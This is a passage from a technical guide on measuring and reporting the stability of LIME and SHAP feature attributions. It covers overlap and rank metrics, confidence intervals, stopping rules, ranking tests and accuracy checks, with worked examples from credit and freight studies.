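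ProxySPEX can also miss an interaction among words when smaller groups of those words have little effect. In the "never fails" example, neither word has any effect on average, because removing "never" turns praise into criticism if "fails" is present but does the opposite if "fails" is missing. A boosted tree is therefore unlikely to split on either word first. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their trees did worse on interactions of this kind.

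When an answer needs several pieces of evidence together, masks that remove less text make that evidence easier to find. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore limit how much of the text their LIME variant removes at once. If an answer needs ten of a text's 40 sentences, a mask that removes three sentences at random keeps all ten 41% of the time.

Masks that remove only a few sentences miss repeated evidence. If ten sentences each state the answer, removing three never changes the output, so all ten get scores near zero. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found the same failure when it removed duplicated sentences one at a time. This failure probably explains why removing one at a time did so badly on TracLLM's five repeated instructions. To find both necessary and repeated evidence, an analyst needs some masks that remove only a few sentences and others that keep only a few.

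## How to measure and report the stability of an explanation

To measure stability, an analyst changes one thing, explains the prediction again and compares the two explanations. Changing the random seed shows how much the explanation varies from run to run. Changing the input slightly shows how sensitive the explanation is to the input, which the local Lipschitz estimate measures. Changing the background data or kernel width shows how much the explanation depends on these settings. If several of these change together, the comparison can't separate their effects. Knab and colleagues point out that someone who sees LIME's explanations vary can't tell which part of the process is responsible.

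Retraining the model can also change the explanation. Hwang and colleagues compared the effects of retraining and of rerunning SHAP with newly drawn background rows. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on two datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, while rerunning SHAP did so on two with about 45,000 rows. An analyst testing whether one model's explanation is repeatable has to keep that model fixed.

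### Comparing lists and rankings

The simplest measure is the fraction of the top k features that two runs share. Suppose three runs select {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, C}. The first and third runs share all three features, and each of the other two pairs shares two of three, so the average overlap is (2/3 + 1 + 2/3)/3, or 0.78. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists, which gives 1/2, 1 and 1/2 for the three pairs and an average of 0.67. A reader therefore needs to know which formula the analyst used.

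The overlap expected by chance also depends on the list length, k, and the number of features, d. Two random lists of 10 features share five on average when d is 20, but only 0.1 when d is 1,000.

Spearman's rank correlation compares complete rankings. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With many features, the order of the unimportant ones largely determines the result. If two runs rank the same ten features first in the same order but put the other 990 in random order, the correlation is only about 0.03.

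Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, found that the most stable explanations came from different models depending on whether they compared full feature rankings or only the top five. They trained models with 47 features to predict whether medical supplies travel by air, repeated the training 20 times with new data splits and compared the average SHAP importances. Logistic regression had the most consistent full ranking, with a correlation of 0.917, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for two tree ensembles. But the tree ensembles had the most consistent top fives, with Jaccard indices of 0.80 and 0.76. Their correlations were lower because of the many features with importances near zero.

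A high correlation can also mislead. The complete feature rankings from different kinds of model had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 because most features barely mattered in any of the models, but the average Jaccard index for their top five features was only 0.44.

The Euclidean distance between two lists of attributions doesn't depend on ranks, but it can hide changes that a reader would notice. Hwang and colleagues explained a neural network's predictions for 9,000 borrowers, using ten features and 100 random background rows. The distance between two runs never exceeded the paper's reference value for random variation, but the top three features differed in 49% of comparisons and the top feature in 43%. KernelSHAP had evaluated every coalition, so these differences came from the choice of background rows. With 1,600 rows, the top three still differed in 19% of comparisons.

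### Relative standard deviation

The TimeSHAP study measures stability with the relative standard deviation, which is misleading when a feature's mean score is close to zero. Suppose one feature scores 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 in three runs, and another scores −0.018, 0.002 and 0.022. Both have a standard deviation of 0.02, but dividing by the means gives relative standard deviations of 0.04 and 10, so the second feature looks 250 times less stable.

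Dividing every standard deviation by the same number avoids this. A suitable number is the gap between the largest and smallest attributions in the explanation. Here that gap is about 0.5, which gives 0.04 for both features.

### VSI and CSI

Visani and colleagues designed two indices for repeated LIME runs, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average overlap between the selected features, so the three runs above score 78. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) checks whether a feature that several runs select also gets similar scores in them:

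1. For each run that selects the feature, calculate a 95% confidence interval for its slope.
2. Find the share of pairs of intervals that overlap at all.
3. Average these shares over the features.

Suppose the intervals for A are 0.30–0.40, 0.35–0.45 and 0.42–0.52. The first and third don't overlap but the other two pairs do, so A scores 2/3. If the intervals for B all overlap, and those for C do too, the CSI is (2/3 + 1 + 1)/3, or 89 out of 100. Only one run selected D, so D has no pair of intervals to compare and affects only the VSI.

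The intervals assume that the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed. Visani and colleagues couldn't use a standard test of whether two slopes are equal, because LIME's ridge penalty biases the slopes by an amount that varies with the sample.

Scores can vary widely between runs even when the CSI is high, because the index counts two intervals as agreeing whenever they overlap. Two correct, unbiased intervals of equal width overlap more than 99% of the time, however wide they are. Intervals of −0.25 to 0.05 and −0.05 to 0.25 count as agreement, for example, although the two estimates have opposite signs. An analyst should therefore report the widths of the intervals along with the CSI. A low CSI shows that scores vary more than LIME's regression predicts, perhaps because each run selects different features alongside the one being scored.

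Both indices require complete reruns, so ten repeats take ten times as many model runs as one explanation.

### Confidence intervals and a stopping rule for SHAP

With permutation sampling, a 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The analyst can calculate it from the contributions already sampled, without extra model runs. The interval assumes enough permutations for the average contribution to be roughly normally distributed.

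For KernelSHAP, the regression makes the variance harder to calculate. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) estimates it by also fitting the regression to small batches of the same sample. Suppose 20,000 coalitions are split into 20 batches of 1,000, and a feature's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.02 across the batches. Dividing by √20 gives a standard error of about 0.0045 for the full sample, and a 95% interval of ±0.009.

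The calculation needs no extra model runs, but it assumes that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions. Covert and Lee found this pattern in experiments but did not prove it. Later results by Liu and colleagues support it when the number of coalitions grows somewhat faster than the number of features.

Each batch also has to be large enough to determine all the attributions. For 1,000 features, KernelSHAP's default budget supplies at most 2,024 distinct equations, barely enough for two batches. The analyst therefore needs a much larger budget to measure the uncertainty this way.

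Covert and Lee suggest stopping when

largest standard error < t · (largest attribution − smallest attribution)

with t set to 0.01, for example. The same calculation can forecast the budget. If the largest standard error is 5% of the gap after 2,000 coalitions, reducing it to 1% takes 25 times as many, or 50,000. In the paper's tests, the forecasts started too high and became more accurate as sampling continued. These tests checked the forecasts and not how often the 95% intervals contained the true values.

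Small attributions can still be in the wrong order after the rule is met. If the attributions range from −0.1 to 0.4, sampling stops once every standard error is below 0.005, but errors near that size can be too large to separate near-ties like the one in the section on sampling error. An explanation with hundreds of features usually has many near-ties.

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) and *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) both derive confidence intervals for a feature's importance across a whole population. These intervals can be narrow even when the explanation for one patient changes from run to run, so they don't measure the stability of an individual explanation.

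### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, versions of LIME and KernelSHAP that attach a *credible interval* to each score. Under the methods' assumptions, a 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the score that unlimited sampling would give. Both methods treat the difference between the model and the linear surrogate as normally distributed noise, with more noise for masks with less weight. They calculate the intervals from the same model runs as the scores.

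They can also estimate how many masks an explanation needs in total:

4s² / (π̄ · (W/z)²)

Here s² is the surrogate's weighted mean squared error on a small first sample, π̄ is the average weight of the masks, W is the desired half-width of the score's interval, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If s is 0.1, every weight is 1 and W is 0.01, the formula gives about 1,540 masks.

The formula doesn't include the number of features, so it underestimates how many masks are needed for inputs with many features. With 1,000 features and 1,540 masks, the standard-error formula for LIME in an earlier section gives an interval of about ±0.017 instead of ±0.01. Slack and colleagues tested the method on images with only 20 regions and on two tables. Even among images of the handwritten digit 4, the estimated number of extra masks ranged from 200 to 20,000 at the stricter settings, so a number that is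 enough for one input may be far too small for another.

They also propose concentrating model runs on the masks for which the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain. On photographs of French bulldogs, the surrogate's estimated error settled within a few hundred runs, compared with more than 1,000 for random masks.

As the number of masks grows, the width of the intervals shrinks towards zero, even if a straight line describes the model badly. A narrow interval therefore shows that LIME has found its best linear fit, while the remaining error s² measures how well that fit matches the model.

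### Testing the order of the top features

Readers often care more about the ranking than about the exact scores. An ordinary test of whether the top feature really beats the runner-up gives too many false positives, because the analyst chooses the pair after seeing the scores. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use a test that corrects for this choice. When the runner-up is the closest rival, the test reduces to checking whether

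(φ₁ − φ₂) / √(e₁² + e₂²) > 1.96

for an error limit of 5%, where φ₁ and φ₂ are the two estimates and e₁ and e₂ their standard errors. If the estimates are 0.30 and 0.25 and both standard errors are 0.02, the ratio is 1.77 and the order remains unproven. About 23% more samples would be enough if the estimates stayed the same.

After confirming first place, the procedure tests the second against all lower ranks and continues until a test fails. Another version tests only whether the right features are in the top k, in any order. Both work on a finished explanation without further model runs. They assume that the scores are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with known variances. KernelSHAP's scores aren't fully independent because they come from the same coalitions, but in the paper's experiments the error rates stayed within the limits.

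If an analyst repeats the test after every batch of samples and stops at the first success, each attempt adds another chance of a false positive. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two methods that address this problem. SPRT-SHAP requires stronger evidence, so the analyst can test at any time. StableSHAP discards the samples for two features whose order is unclear and draws a new, larger set for them. Goldwasser and Hooker also adapted S-LIME's test to fit their framework.

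The table gives the reported results. For the ranking methods, it shows the highest error rate among 30 inputs per dataset, with 50 runs for each input.

| Method | Extra model runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BayesLIME, 95% intervals | none | contained the reference score 91.4–97.2% of the time |
| BayesSHAP, 95% intervals | none | contained the reference score 87.9–98.4% of the time |
| Ranking test on a finished SHAP explanation, 5% limit | none | at most 4% errors |
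| StableSHAP, 10% limit | until the test succeeds or the budget runs out | at most 10% errors |
| SPRT-SHAP, 10% limit | same | no errors where it finished |
| Adapted S-LIME, 10% limit | same | at most 6% errors where it finished |

The reference scores for the first two rows came from 10,000 masks, while the intervals used 100, so the coverage figures measure only sampling error.

A run of the ranking tests counts as error-free if it confirms nothing, which makes low error rates easier to reach. On German credit data with 20 features, the 5% test failed to confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. SPRT-SHAP always confirmed which five features ranked highest, but it failed to confirm their order in nine of ten settings. These datasets had 12 to 30 features, so the results are weak evidence about inputs with thousands.

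### A procedure for checking and reporting

1. **Fix the question.** Choose the model output to explain, the value function and the population that the background data should represent. Save the background rows.
2. **Repeat with different seeds.** Use at least five runs. If a feature ranks first in 80% of runs, five runs will still all agree about a third of the time, so ten are better. Check that a new seed really changes the masks, because Hwang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's seed setting doesn't control all of its coalition sampling.
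3. **Raise the budget until the ranking settles.** Double the number of masks and compare the top features again. When the runs agree, confirm the result with new seeds at the same budget, since the first agreement may be luck. Then draw new background rows to see whether there were enough of them.
4. **Vary the settings one at a time.** Try another reasonable background population, kernel width or set of window boundaries. Compare the resulting change with the differences between seeds. If it is no larger, it may be sampling noise.
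5. **Merge what remains unresolved.** Report features as tied if their order keeps changing. If they carry much the same information, as neighbouring time steps do, group them and explain the prediction again. Grouping gives a new set of scores, so say that the features were grouped.
6. **Report the settings and the variation along with the scores.** Include the software version, the number of masks, the number of background rows and the number of runs.

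Explaining one prediction five times at each of three budgets, each double the last, takes as long as 35 explanations at the first budget. With 100 features, 100 background rows, one millisecond per model run and KernelSHAP's default as the first budget, that is about 2.2 hours. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a graphics card to explain the predictions for their 9,000 borrowers once, so five runs would take about five days. An analyst with that many predictions can use a sample of them to choose the budget, then repeat the explanations that matter most, such as those for refused loans.

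A confident prediction is no reason to skip the check. The refused applicant in the first section, whose top three reasons changed completely between runs, had a predicted probability of bad credit risk of 0.94. Hwang and colleagues summarise five runs for this applicant as follows:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
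| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

No feature ranked in the top three in at least four runs, which is the paper's illustrative threshold for a stable reason. This case is unusually bad, since the median applicant in the dataset had three features that met the threshold. The runs used 1,024 of the 65,536 possible coalitions for 16 features. Evaluating all of them would take 64 times as long but would remove the variation from coalition sampling, leaving only the variation from the choice of background rows. Until the lender does this, it has no sound basis for telling the applicant which three factors mattered most.

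### Repeatable explanations can be wrong

Fixing the random seed makes every run identical but doesn't make any score more accurate. A program that returned the same list of scores for every applicant would also pass all the overlap checks, and its local Lipschitz estimate would be zero. Visani and colleagues likewise warn that LIME's explanations can be consistent across runs and still approximate the model poorly.

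SHAP users often save time by replacing the training data with a few cluster averages, and Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. They also compared the results with explanations that used the full training set as background. For a decision tree that predicts loan defaults, the top three features differed from the full-background ones in 89% of comparisons with 100 cluster averages, but in only 6% with 100 random rows. The scores may be correct for the value function that the cluster averages define. But an analyst who wanted a comparison with the training population would usually have got the wrong top three, and repeated runs would have varied too little to reveal the problem.

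### Checking against known attributions

An analyst can measure accuracy by running the same method on a model whose correct attributions are known. Balfaqih and Arief checked their own KernelSHAP program on logistic regression. They explained the log-odds, for which a simple formula gives the exact values, and every score differed from its exact value by less than 0.000005.

This test is good for finding programming mistakes, but it can't show how large KernelSHAP's sampling errors would be for a model with interactions. The log-odds here are additive, so KernelSHAP has no sampling error once it has enough coalitions.

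A tree ensemble trained on the same table is a harder test. The analyst calculates its exact SHAP values with the version of TreeSHAP that averages over background rows, then runs KernelSHAP with the same rows and the planned budget. If KernelSHAP gets the top features wrong, the budget is probably too small for a neural network with similar interactions. If it gets them right, that is weaker evidence that the budget is large enough, because the network's interactions may be stronger than the trees'.

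An analyst can test LIME on a hand-written rule that uses only a few known features, checking whether LIME finds those features and gives the others scores near zero. Exact Shapley values are the wrong standard for LIME because it does not estimate them.

In a deletion test on the real models, Balfaqih and Arief replaced the five highest-ranked features with their averages and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The average change was 18.3 percentage points for SHAP's top five, 16.3 for LIME's and 4.7 for five random features. Most of the features were yes/no indicators, for which an average is an impossible value, so they repeated the test with values drawn from the training data and got changes of 19.3, 17.9 and 5.9 points. Both methods had clearly found features that the models use. But the test can't confirm the scores themselves, because reversing the order of the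 top five or multiplying every score by ten would give the same result.
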